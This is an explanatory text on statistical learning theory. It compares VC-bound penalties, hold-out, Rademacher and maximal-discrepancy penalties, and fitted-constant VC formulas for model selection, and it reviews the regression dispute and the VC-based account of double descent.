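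A is probably the wrong choice. Minimising the training error makes it underestimate the true error on average, so A's true error is likely to be 10% or more. For A to be better, B's true error would have to exceed its training error by at least 8 points. In the Gaussian model, this gap is 1.6 points for a random consistent plane in 50 dimensions, and it averages 6.5 points even for the worst consistent plane on the curve used earlier. Noisy labels can widen the gap, so this doesn't prove that B is better.

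| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute bound | 0.293 | 0.390 | A |
| Relative bound | 0.317 | 0.586 | A |
| Hypergeometric bound, ghost sample of 2,000 | 0.240 | 0.256 | A |
| Absolute bound, penalty multiplied by 0.4 | 0.177 | 0.168 | B |
| Absolute bound with the annealed entropy, inputs on a 20-dimensional subspace | 0.283 | 0.269 | B |

Even the hypergeometric bound favours A, though by less than two points.

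In the last row, the bound is looser for B than for A. Suppose A's planes use 10 of the 50 features, B's use all of them, and the inputs lie on a 20-dimensional subspace. The 10 features can still vary independently, so the growth function is about right for A. For B, the logarithm of the number of possible labellings falls from 262 to 119. The distribution-free bound therefore overstates B's capacity term by a factor of more than two and A's by very little, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

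According to *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation*, the choice is safe if the error estimate for every class is off by less than half the difference in true error between the best class and the next best. If A and B had true errors of 10% and 4%, each estimate would have to be within 3 points of the true error, apart from any estimation error they share. VC penalties of 19 and 37 points are too large to guarantee that accuracy.

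### Two cases where it worked

A very loose bound sometimes still has its minimum at or near the best setting. In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Burges (1998) trained support vector machines on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and measured their error on 60,000 others. The only setting to choose was the width of the Gaussian function that the classifier uses to compare images. Burges computed a VC bound at each width, using an estimate of the VC dimension based on the margin. The bound was about 100 times the measured error, but both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best one. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

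A second bound was tighter. Like the earlier 50/2,001, it was based on how few examples determine the plane. It had no minimum in the range of widths tested, so it couldn't be used to choose one. The looser bound probably worked partly because this type of classifier often makes almost no training errors at any width. The ranking of widths then depends only on the order of their capacities, so multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't change it. Burges notes that the looser bound isn't rigorous here, because the margin depends on the data.

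In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 600 digit images and tested it on another 600. They penalised large weights and varied the strength of the penalty. The VC bound and the test error were lowest at the same strength, where the test error was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% with almost no penalty. They used an effective capacity as the VC dimension, rather than the number of weights. This effective capacity shrinks as the penalty grows, and at the best setting it was a third of the nominal value.

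### The intervals experiment

When we know how the data were generated, we can test the bounds more stringently by computing the true error of every candidate. Kearns and colleagues drew points uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct labels alternate over 100 segments of equal width, and noise flips each training label with probability 20%. Class d contains every function that changes its label at most d times, so its VC dimension is within one of d. A fast algorithm finds the lowest training error in each class exactly, so the results don't depend on an imperfect training method.

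They compared three ways of choosing d.

- The VC rule minimises $\hat R+\frac dm\Big(1+\sqrt{1+\hat R\,m/d}\Big)$, where $\hat R$ is the lowest training error in class d.
- Minimum description length (MDL) minimises $H(\hat R)+H(d/m)$, where H(p) is the number of bits per item needed to record which items belong to a fraction p of a list. The first term pays for listing the training errors and the second for listing the places where the label changes.
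- Hold-out trains on 90% of the examples and picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the other 10%. The paper calls this cross-validation.

The VC rule here penalises complexity far less than the bound does. Kearns and colleagues replaced Vapnik's d(ln(2m/d) + 1) with d because the logarithmic factor made the rule uncompetitive. Even Vapnik's version has only half the penalty in the relative bound.

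A rough calculation for 2,000 examples shows why. A function with 100 label changes has a training error of about 0.17, and a constant function about 0.49. Without the logarithm, the totals are about 0.33 and 0.49, so the rule selects the right complexity. With the logarithm, the total for 100 changes rises to about 0.71, so the rule selects the constant function, which is no better than guessing. By the same estimate, it would keep selecting the constant function until it had more than 4,000 examples.

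No method was best at every sample size. The figures are averages over 10 trials.

| Examples | Lowest error | Highest error | What the rules select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | MDL | VC rule | MDL fits every noisy label; the VC rule selects too few changes |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | VC rule | MDL | The VC rule settles at 100 changes from about 1,500 examples; MDL still fits every noisy label |
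| Above about 2,500 | VC rule and MDL, nearly equal | Hold-out, by a little | VC rule and MDL both select 100; hold-out varies around it |

In the first two ranges, hold-out came second. It approached 100 changes faster than the VC rule, overshot a little, and never quite settled.

MDL selects far too many changes because it takes the simplest function that makes no training errors. Two neighbouring points in the same segment have different labels if the noise flipped exactly one of them, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With the extra changes at the true boundaries, m examples have about 0.32m + 36 label changes, or 676 when m = 2,000. While MDL overfits in this way, the error stays near 20%. At 40% noise, MDL had not recovered by 15,000 examples, but without noise all three methods did about equally well.

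Kearns and colleagues tried to repair the rule by halving the VC penalty. This reduced the error for small samples, but the rule then began to fit noise, and it needed more examples than MDL to return to 100 changes. Strengthening the MDL penalty by a quarter caused the opposite problem, because the MDL rule then selected no changes until it had nearly 2,000 examples. So on this problem no constant multiplier worked well at every sample size.

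### Why every fixed penalty fails somewhere

Kearns and colleagues proved that this weakness applies to any rule that scores a class by its training error and d/m, and gives a worse score if either increases. For every sample size m, there are two problems such that any such rule has an error on at least one of them that exceeds the lowest available by a constant that doesn't shrink with m.

In the noise problem, every correct label is 0, so the best function has no label changes. Some training labels are flipped, and each extra pair of changes lets the function fit at least one more of them. The training error therefore falls steadily to zero while the true error rises.

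In the parity problem, the inputs are long strings of random bits, and the correct label says whether the number of 1s among the first m/2 bits is odd. Class d contains the functions that check whether the number of 1s is odd in some subset of the first d bits. A function that ignores any of the first m/2 bits agrees with the correct label on exactly half of all inputs. Every function in the classes below m/2 therefore does no better than guessing, while class m/2 contains the perfect classifier.

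Suppose a rule selects the large class in the parity problem, as it should. It must then give a better score to a large class with no training errors than to any small class with many. In the noise problem, the large class has no training errors either, so its score is at least as good as before. The smallest classes there have at least as many training errors as in the parity problem, so their scores are at least as bad. The rule therefore rejects them again and fits the noise. (To make the training errors comparable, the proof adds an input to the parity problem on which all the functions agree.)

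Hold-out does well on both problems because it measures the error on new examples instead of inferring it from the training error. Kearns and colleagues concede that they had to tune the two problems to the sample size, and that parity has an unusually abrupt learning curve. But the theorem covers the VC penalty multiplied by any constant, with or without the logarithm.

### What hold-out costs

Let γ be the fraction of examples saved for testing. If there are K candidates, the textbook formula and the union bound limit the difference between test error and true error for all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected candidate's true error exceeds the lowest among the candidates by at most

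$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\gamma m}}.$$

The candidates themselves are worse than they could be, since they were trained on only (1 − γ)m examples. Kearns and colleagues show that the error of hold-out with m examples is at most the error of any other selection method with (1 − γ)m examples, plus a term of the same form as the one above. This holds for each problem, not only for the worst one.

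With 2,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and 50 candidates, the formula gives an upper limit of 28 percentage points on the loss. Its looseness doesn't affect the choice, because hold-out compares the candidates' errors on the same test set, so any correction for the size of that set would be the same for all of them. If A and B had true errors of 10% and 4%, comparing their errors on 200 held-out examples would rank them correctly about 99% of the time.

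Training on fewer examples raises error only a little if the learning curve is smooth, but can raise it a lot if the curve drops suddenly. For the plane with weights of +1 or −1, the limit on error from error shells was zero with 90 examples and 24% with 80, so someone who held out 10 of 90 examples could miss the drop.

In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, Kearns studied how many examples to hold out for testing. On the intervals problem with 5,000 examples and 30% noise, any test fraction between 10% and 50% worked almost equally well when the target had 10 segments, but holding out half was clearly worse when it had 100. Holding out about 10% was close to the best for 10, 100 and 500 segments.

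Blanchard and Massart (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, give a sharper guarantee for hold-out in terms of excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. On average, the selected candidate's excess error is at most three times that of the best candidate, plus a usually small term proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. How fast this term shrinks depends on how noisy the labels are near the boundary between the two classes. Hold-out gets the right rate even when the noise level is unknown, but designing a penalty that does the same is very hard.

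They call it somewhat disappointing that a method as crude as hold-out works so well. In theory, nobody could show that penalties improve on it, and in practice the constants in the penalties were too pessimistic or depended on the unknown distribution. Vladimir Koltchinskii, whose lecture they were discussing, replied in *Rejoinder* (2007) that he didn't expect the constants to remain prohibitively large forever, and that penalties can take account of the structure of a particular problem.

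### Penalties computed from the data

The theorem about the two problems doesn't cover penalties that depend on more than the training error and d/m. One such penalty measures how well the class can fit random noise on the actual training inputs. Lozano tested it on the intervals problem in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*. (A Rademacher variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability.) Computing the penalty for one class takes four steps.

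1. Flip each training label with probability 1/2, and record +1 for each example whose label was kept and −1 for each one flipped.
2. Find the classifier in the class that best fits the new labels.
3. Find the one that best fits the exact opposite of the new labels.
4. For each of the two, add up the recorded signs of the examples on which it disagrees with the original labels, and divide by m. The penalty is the larger of the two absolute values.

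The penalty is about one half if the class can produce every labelling, because one of the two classifiers is then wrong on exactly the examples marked +1. It is close to zero if the class is very small, because the signs mostly cancel.

The expected largest gap between training and true error in the class is at most twice the expected penalty, and both the gap and the penalty stay close to their expected values. Lozano adds the penalty once, not twice, so the total isn't a guaranteed bound.

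The experiment used 100 segments, 20% noise and between 50 and 2,000 examples, with 10 trials for each size. The Rademacher penalty gave a lower error than the VC rule (without the logarithm) up to about 1,300 examples, and almost the same error after that. It matched 10% hold-out up to about 900 examples and then did better. At 1,000 examples, the Rademacher penalty's minimum was already near 100 label changes, while the VC rule's was at fewer changes. Unlike the halved VC penalty, the Rademacher penalty didn't go through a period of fitting noise.

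A related penalty is the maximal discrepancy, which *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (Su, 2019) credits to Bartlett and colleagues (2002). The training sample is split into two halves, and the penalty is the largest amount by which a classifier's error on the second half can exceed its error on the first. Computing it takes one extra training run, which flips all the labels in the second half and finds the lowest training error e on the altered sample. The maximal discrepancy is then 1 − 2e.

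We can check the size of the maximal discrepancy on thresholds when every correct label is 0, because Kolmogorov's result gives the exact answer in that case. With 2,000 examples, the largest amount by which any threshold's true error exceeds its training error is typically 1.4 points. The maximal discrepancy between two halves of 1,000 is typically 2.8 points, twice as much.

Su compared a VC-type penalty with four data-dependent ones on decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In simulations, an appropriate data-dependent penalty did better than cross-validation. That is encouraging, but a user has to know which penalty is appropriate.

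These penalties use all the data for training, but they require finding the lowest training error on random labels, which is intractable for most classes. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) describes the Rademacher penalty as appealing in theory but problematic in applications, and proposes a hold-out penalty as a more tractable alternative. If the candidates are large neural networks that can all fit random labels, each gets the same penalty of about one half, so the rule selects the one with the lowest training error.

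### Which method to use

When the examples are independent and there is no reason to expect a sudden drop in the learning curve, a good approach is to hold out about 10% of the data and select the candidate with the fewest errors on it. If the held-out set would be too small to tell the candidates apart, cross-validation is a better choice. It is more stable in practice but has less theory behind it. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) sets a minimal requirement that cross-validation estimate the error at least as well as the training error does.

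The selected model's hold-out error is not a reliable estimate of its true error, because the same examples were used to select it. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) points out that adding candidates can only lower the best cross-validation error, but may loosen the guarantee. A reliable bound on the selected model's error needs separate examples that were not used in the selection.

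Hold-out doesn't reliably identify the correct model when several candidates predict almost equally well. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains that in this case the probability of selecting the wrong model may not shrink to zero as the data grow, unless almost all of the data are used for testing. This rarely matters for prediction, because the candidates have nearly the same error.

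A penalty makes sense if every example is needed for training, or if the examples come from different distributions, so that a held-out part doesn't represent the rest. Blanchard and Massart give the second case as a strong reason to keep working on penalties. The Rademacher penalty and the maximal discrepancy are suitable if the lowest training error can be found exactly. Otherwise, a VC penalty is suitable if its constant is fitted to the data rather than taken from the theorem.

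There are three ways to see whether a penalty is too strong.

- **Shrink it.** Multiply the penalty by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and so on, and note when the choice changes. For A and B this happens at 0.45, so the choice of A depends on a constant that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the choice stays the same down to 0.1, the looseness probably doesn't matter.
- **Repeat the selection on parts of the data.** In the intervals problem, the VC rule selected about 40 changes with 500 examples and 100 with 1,500. A choice that keeps growing with the sample suggests too strong a penalty, although the best complexity can also grow if no class contains the correct classifier. If the penalty is too weak, the rule tends to select the largest classes or those without training errors.
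- **Measure one gap.** Train the largest class on 1,800 examples and compare its training error with its error on the other 200. If the gap for B is about 3 points, a penalty of 37 points is more than ten times too strong.

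## Calibrating the penalty with fitted constants and estimated dimensions

A VC penalty depends on a dimension and a few constants. Many users keep the formula but estimate these numbers from measurements instead of taking them from theorems. This can make the penalty much more realistic, but the resulting bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Lower constants

The relative bound belongs to a family of formulas with two adjustable constants, a₁ and a₂:

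$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4\times\text{training error}}{\varepsilon}}\right),$$

$$\varepsilon=\frac{a_1}{m}\left(d\Big(\ln\frac{a_2m}{d}+1\Big)+\ln\frac4\delta\right).$$

The proof gives a₁ = 4, from the exponent in the relative theorem, and a₂ = 2, from the ghost sample. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, consider these worst-case values too crude for real data. They recommend a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, or a₁ = a₂ = 1 for clean data from well-separated classes. On the running example, the three choices give limits of 0.547, 0.358 and 0.119.

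The lower limits may well be true for a particular data set, but the theorem no longer implies them. In Lee and Cherkassky's tests, the formula with constants of 1 and 1 matched the test error on clean images of digits, but it failed after they added 5% label noise, giving a value below the test error.

Fitted constants also lose the guarantee for choosing between models. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* shows that a selection rule can use any approximate upper bound on the error, including one computed from the data. The excess error of the selected classifier is then close to the best trade-off, across classes, between a class's average penalty and the excess error of its best classifier. This guarantee requires penalties that bound the error. The Rademacher penalty and the maximal discrepancy can meet this condition with suitable constants, but a VC penalty scaled down until it looks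 right doesn't.

### Measuring a VC dimension

For most classes nobody can calculate the VC dimension. *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) proposed estimating it by experiment. The idea is that a class with a larger dimension can show a larger gap between its error rates on two data sets, and that this gap depends mainly on the number of examples per unit of dimension. McDonald and colleagues describe the procedure.

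1. Generate 2n labelled examples, independent of the training sample, and split them into two halves.
2. Flip every label in the second half.
3. Train the classifier on all 2n examples together.
4. Compute its error on each half, using the original labels for both, and record the gap.
5. Repeat this many times, average the gaps, and do the same for several values of n.
6. Find the d for which a theoretical curve passes closest to the averages.

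With the labels flipped on the second half of the data, ordinary training can search for the largest gap in error between the two halves. A classifier that fits the altered data well agrees with the original labels on the first half and disagrees with them on the second. The maximal discrepancy can be computed the same way.

With τ = n/d, the curve is 1 for τ below one half, and otherwise

$$\Phi(\tau)=0.16\,\frac{\ln 2\tau+1}{\tau-0.149}\left(1+\sqrt{1+1.2\,\frac{\tau-0.149}{\ln 2\tau+1}}\right).$$

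The general form of the curve comes from theory, but Vapnik and colleagues found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. The constant 0.149 makes the curve start at exactly 1. For a class of VC dimension 50 and two halves of 2,000 examples each, the curve gives a gap of 9 percentage points, while the absolute bound gives 37.

A short calculation suggests what the fitted constants describe. Suppose we use least squares to fit a plane through the origin to random labels, with Gaussian inputs and many dimensions. Each example pulls the plane slightly towards its own label, with a strength that depends only on τ. The procedure would record a gap equal to the share of labels the plane classifies correctly minus the share it classifies incorrectly.

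| Examples in each half, divided by d | Fitted curve | Least-squares plane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

So the curve is close to what an ordinary training method achieves, but the largest gap in the class is bigger because least squares doesn't minimise the number of errors. An algorithm that did minimise errors would find larger gaps, and the procedure would give a dimension above 50 for the same planes. A poor algorithm would find smaller gaps and make the class look simpler than it is.

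Thresholds on a line show a similar problem. When every correct label is 0, their maximal discrepancy between two halves of 1,000 is typically 2.8 points, as before, but the curve gives 1.8 points for their dimension of 1. Someone who measured 2.8 points would estimate their dimension as 2.6.

McDonald and colleagues assume that the measured gaps scatter around the curve for the true dimension, which fails for thresholds. Under this assumption, the chance that the estimate misses the true dimension by more than a given margin falls exponentially with the number of training runs. They then put the estimate plus that margin into the usual VC bound, and add the chance of a larger error to the bound's failure probability.

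With an estimate of 50 and a margin of 5, the absolute bound for the running example rises from 0.370 to 0.385, so an imprecise estimate of the dimension loosens the bound only slightly. But the constants in their theorem are so large that guaranteeing a margin of 5 around a true dimension of 50 at 95% confidence takes more than 100 million training runs. That might be feasible for a linear classifier on fewer than 100 examples per run, but not for a large network. In simulations, the method needs far fewer runs to recover the known dimension of linear classifiers.

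McDonald and colleagues therefore kept the worst-case constants and replaced only the dimension with an estimate. Their bound still holds if the assumption about the curve is correct. Lowering the constants as well removes that guarantee, even if the assumption is correct.

Mpoudeu and Clarke (2019), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, think the 1994 estimator never became popular because it was too unstable. They blame the curve for not following the gap closely enough. Their version is for regression, where the model predicts a number. It fits one model to each half of a resampled data set, tests each on the other half, and compares the two sets of squared errors. The theoretical curve is

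$$c\,\sqrt{\frac dn\,\ln\frac{2en}{d}},$$

and they fit c together with d, trying values from 0.01 to 100. The best c was usually between 1 and 8. They also average the differences between the halves where the theory calls for a maximum, because the maximum gave worse estimates.

The simulations used linear models, whose VC dimension is the number of variables. The correct model had 70 variables, and its estimated VC dimension was about 61 with 700 examples and about 70 with 2,000 examples and well-chosen values of n. The results depended a lot on the choice of n values, especially when data were scarce.

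For models with too few variables, the estimate equalled the smallest n in the list, 100. But a linear model with 60 variables has dimension 60 whatever the data look like. The procedure therefore measures how well the model fits as well as how flexible it is, and its estimate is not the VC dimension that the theorem needs. It is still a reasonable quantity to use when choosing a model. Mpoudeu and Clarke's rule is to pick the model whose size is closest to its own estimate, and in their comparisons this rule was competitive with cross-validation and other standard criteria.

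### The dispute over regression

Regression is where fitted VC penalties have had the most testing. The practical formula multiplies the average squared error on the training data by a factor that depends on p = d/m:

$$\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{p-p\ln p+\dfrac{\ln m}{2m}}}.$$

When the square root reaches 1, the factor is infinite and the rule rejects the model. The expression under the root is the ε from above with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and δ = 4/√m, so the constants are lower than in the theorem and the confidence level depends on the sample size.

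The usual competitors are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed charge for each parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose charge also grows with the logarithm of m. They have close relatives that multiply the training error in the same way. For a polynomial with six coefficients the factors are:

| Method | 30 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike's final prediction error | 1.50 | 1.13 |
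| Schwarz's criterion (BIC) | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| Practical VC formula | 4.18 | 2.01 |
| The same formula with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2 | infinite | infinite |

With the worst-case constants and 30 examples, the rule would reject every model except a constant function. The fitted constants make it usable, though it is still much stricter than the other rules.

The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2001) reported that structural risk minimisation performed poorly overall compared with AIC and BIC. Cherkassky and Ma disputed this in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* (2003). They tested linear models, subset selection (which searches for the best few input variables) and nearest-neighbour regression (which averages the values of the k closest training examples). Structural risk minimisation beat AIC on every data set and performed about as well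 as BIC.

Cherkassky and Ma blamed the conflicting results on the way the book had applied the method, particularly its measure of complexity. For a polynomial with fixed terms, the dimension is the number of coefficients. The dimension is harder to determine for subset selection, because the search itself enlarges the class. Nearest-neighbour regression has no coefficients to count, so a common substitute is m/k, the number of separate groups of k neighbours that the data could form. Cherkassky and Ma proposed a new estimate.

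The VC penalty is unusually sensitive to the complexity estimate k. With 100 examples and k = 20, the VC factor is 3.8. If the right value of k were 10, the factor would be 2.5, about a third lower. The same change lowers Akaike's factor only from 1.50 to 1.22. A comparison that miscounts complexity therefore hurts the VC method most.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003), in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, replied that they had made an honest attempt but had apparently not applied the method optimally. They admitted to careless errors in the original simulation, some of which Cherkassky and Ma had found in source code that Hastie et al. had sent them. Later printings of the book corrected the errors and replaced the verdict "SRM performs poorly overall" with "the performance of SRM is mixed".

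The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither result shows an advantage over BIC, which needs no VC theory.

In *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* (1997), Wallace had already independently repeated an experiment in which Cherkassky, Filip Mulier and Vapnik found the practical VC formula to be the most reliable. The task was to choose the degree, up to 20, of a polynomial fitted to noisy points from a squared sine wave. Wallace generated 1,000 data sets for each of 18 combinations of sample size and noise, and added minimum message length, a relative of minimum description length, to the methods compared.

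The VC formula had a lower average error than all three classical criteria in 17 of the 18 settings, so the original finding largely held up. But it lost to minimum message length in 14 of the 18. The other four were the noisiest settings with 100 examples, where the VC formula almost always chose a constant or a straight line, which happened to be a good choice.

The averages hide an odd pattern, which shows up in the setting with 30 examples and the least noise.

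| | Median squared error | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical VC formula | 0.0043 | 0.23 | 92 |
| Minimum message length | 0.0047 | 0.019 | 2.2 |
| Akaike's final prediction error | 0.0099 | 1.19 | 107 |

A squared error of 92 is absurd for a target function that stays between 0 and 1. It can happen when a high-degree polynomial passes close to all the training points and swings wildly between them. The VC formula typically did as well as minimum message length, but on a small share of data sets its penalty, though far stricter than its rivals', was still too weak to prevent this. Wallace concluded that the results didn't support the claim that the VC method generally has the best average error.

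### Fitting double descent

As a model's number of parameters grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as one would expect from overfitting. Past the point where the model fits every training example, the test error falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. Lee and Cherkassky argue that the classical VC formula fully explains it, provided one uses the right dimension, although the pattern seems to contradict the idea of a complexity penalty.

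In their main experiment, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, with 800 training images and 2,000 test images. They turned each image into a list of random features, each a randomly weighted sum of the pixels with negative results set to zero. They varied the number of features and trained the classifiers either by least squares or as support vector machines.

They estimated the dimension from a standard inequality for planes. If all the inputs lie within a ball of radius 1, then

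$$d\;\le\;\min\big(\lVert w\rVert^2,\ \text{number of features}\big)+1,$$

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the margin bound on the VC dimension in another notation, since a small norm corresponds to a large margin. With few features, the number of features is the smaller quantity, and the estimated dimension grows with the model. With many features, training finds the solution with the smallest norm that fits the data. The norm then falls as features are added, and so does the estimated dimension. The formula therefore produces a curve that falls, rises and falls again.

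This explains why the switch comes at about 800 features for least squares, the number of training examples, but at about 100 for the support vector machine, the number of examples that determine the plane. It also explains why noisy labels, which increase the norm, make the second fall shallower. Near the switching point of a least-squares classifier, more training data can increase the test error because the switching point moves with the sample size. With noisy labels, the best small model also beat the large ones, so Lee and Cherkassky don't claim that larger models are always better.

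They extended the method to networks with a hidden layer trained by gradient descent, for which no formula for the VC dimension exists. They assumed that the squared norm of the last layer's weights could be used in its place, and applied this only to networks that already made almost no training errors. With 2,000 hidden units, the squared norm was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%. For the linear classifier on 2,000 random features, the squared norm was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%.

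How much of this agreement comes from the constants? For the linear classifier, the estimated dimension is 3.3 + 1 = 4.3. With 800 examples and δ = 4/√800, a confidence of only 86%, the formula gives:

| Constants a₁ and a₂ | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 16.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 11.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 3.8% |
| Measured test error | 3.7% |

The close match in the third row depends on constants that Lee and Cherkassky recommend because they fit such data. They also used 3 and 1 on four other data sets, including photographs and recordings of brain activity, which is some evidence that the values transfer. But even the worst-case constants give an informative bound here, so most of the improvement over an ordinary VC bound comes from using a dimension of 4.3. If the dimension were the number of features, every row would be vacuous.

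The first problem with that dimension is that Lee and Cherkassky took the norm from the trained classifier, so the data determined the class. A valid bound would need a series of norm limits fixed in advance, which would loosen it only slightly, and a proof that also covers new inputs falling inside the margin, which is harder to obtain. In *On the Effective VC Dimension*, Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) derived bounds that depend on the data and the algorithm. They avoided the technical obstacles by leaving the standard setting and bounding the error on a particular set of test inputs given in advance, as Bottou later did with the 1,000 digit images.

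The other problem is the radius of the ball. Lee and Cherkassky rescaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and say that this satisfies the condition. But this puts the inputs in a cube, and with 2,000 features the cube's corners are about 45 units from its centre. The dimension estimate for a ball of radius R is R²‖w‖² + 1. If the features were typically about 0.5 in size, R² would be about 500 and the estimate about 1,650, more than twice the number of training examples. The bound is vacuous unless they also shrank the inputs in some other way.

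This could affect the shape of the curve as well as its level. Suppose we add an exact copy of every feature. The smallest-norm solution splits each weight equally between the two copies, so the squared norm halves. The classifier makes the same predictions, and R² doubles, which cancels the fall in the squared norm. If we ignored R², we would estimate that the dimension had roughly halved. Random features aren't copies of one another, so some of the fall in the norm may reflect a real change, but a falling norm alone doesn't show that the class became simpler.

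### Did the critics misread the VC dimension?

Lee and Cherkassky say that deep learning researchers dismissed VC theory because they misunderstood it. They object, for example, to the belief that the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and they are right that it can be larger or smaller than that number. For the class of all networks with a given architecture, however, the known bounds grow with the number of weights, roughly in proportion to weights times layers. The dimension stays small only for a restricted class, such as networks with small norms.

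Lee and Cherkassky also object to a statement by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues that the VC dimension depends on the model family and the data distribution, but not on the training procedure. By the standard definition, the dimension doesn't depend on the distribution, so that part of the statement is wrong. Lee and Cherkassky add that the dimension does depend on the training algorithm, which is true only if the class is the set of classifiers the algorithm can return. That set has a high dimension, because the algorithms that do well on real labels can also fit random labels on the same inputs. Limiting the norm is a better answer to the random-label experiment, because noisy labels lead to larger norms, but the limit again has to be fixed before seeing the data.

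Lee and Cherkassky also complain that critics use the absolute bound, whose penalty shrinks like √(d/m), when VC theory also offers the relative bound, which shrinks like d/m for classifiers without training errors. In their example, d/m = 0.1 and the two rates are about 33% and 10%. These figures leave out the constants and the logarithms. Including them, with the constants from the theorem and without the small confidence term, gives 63% for the absolute bound and 160% for the relative bound. Even with Lee and Cherkassky's preferred constants of 3 and 1, the relative formula gives 99%.
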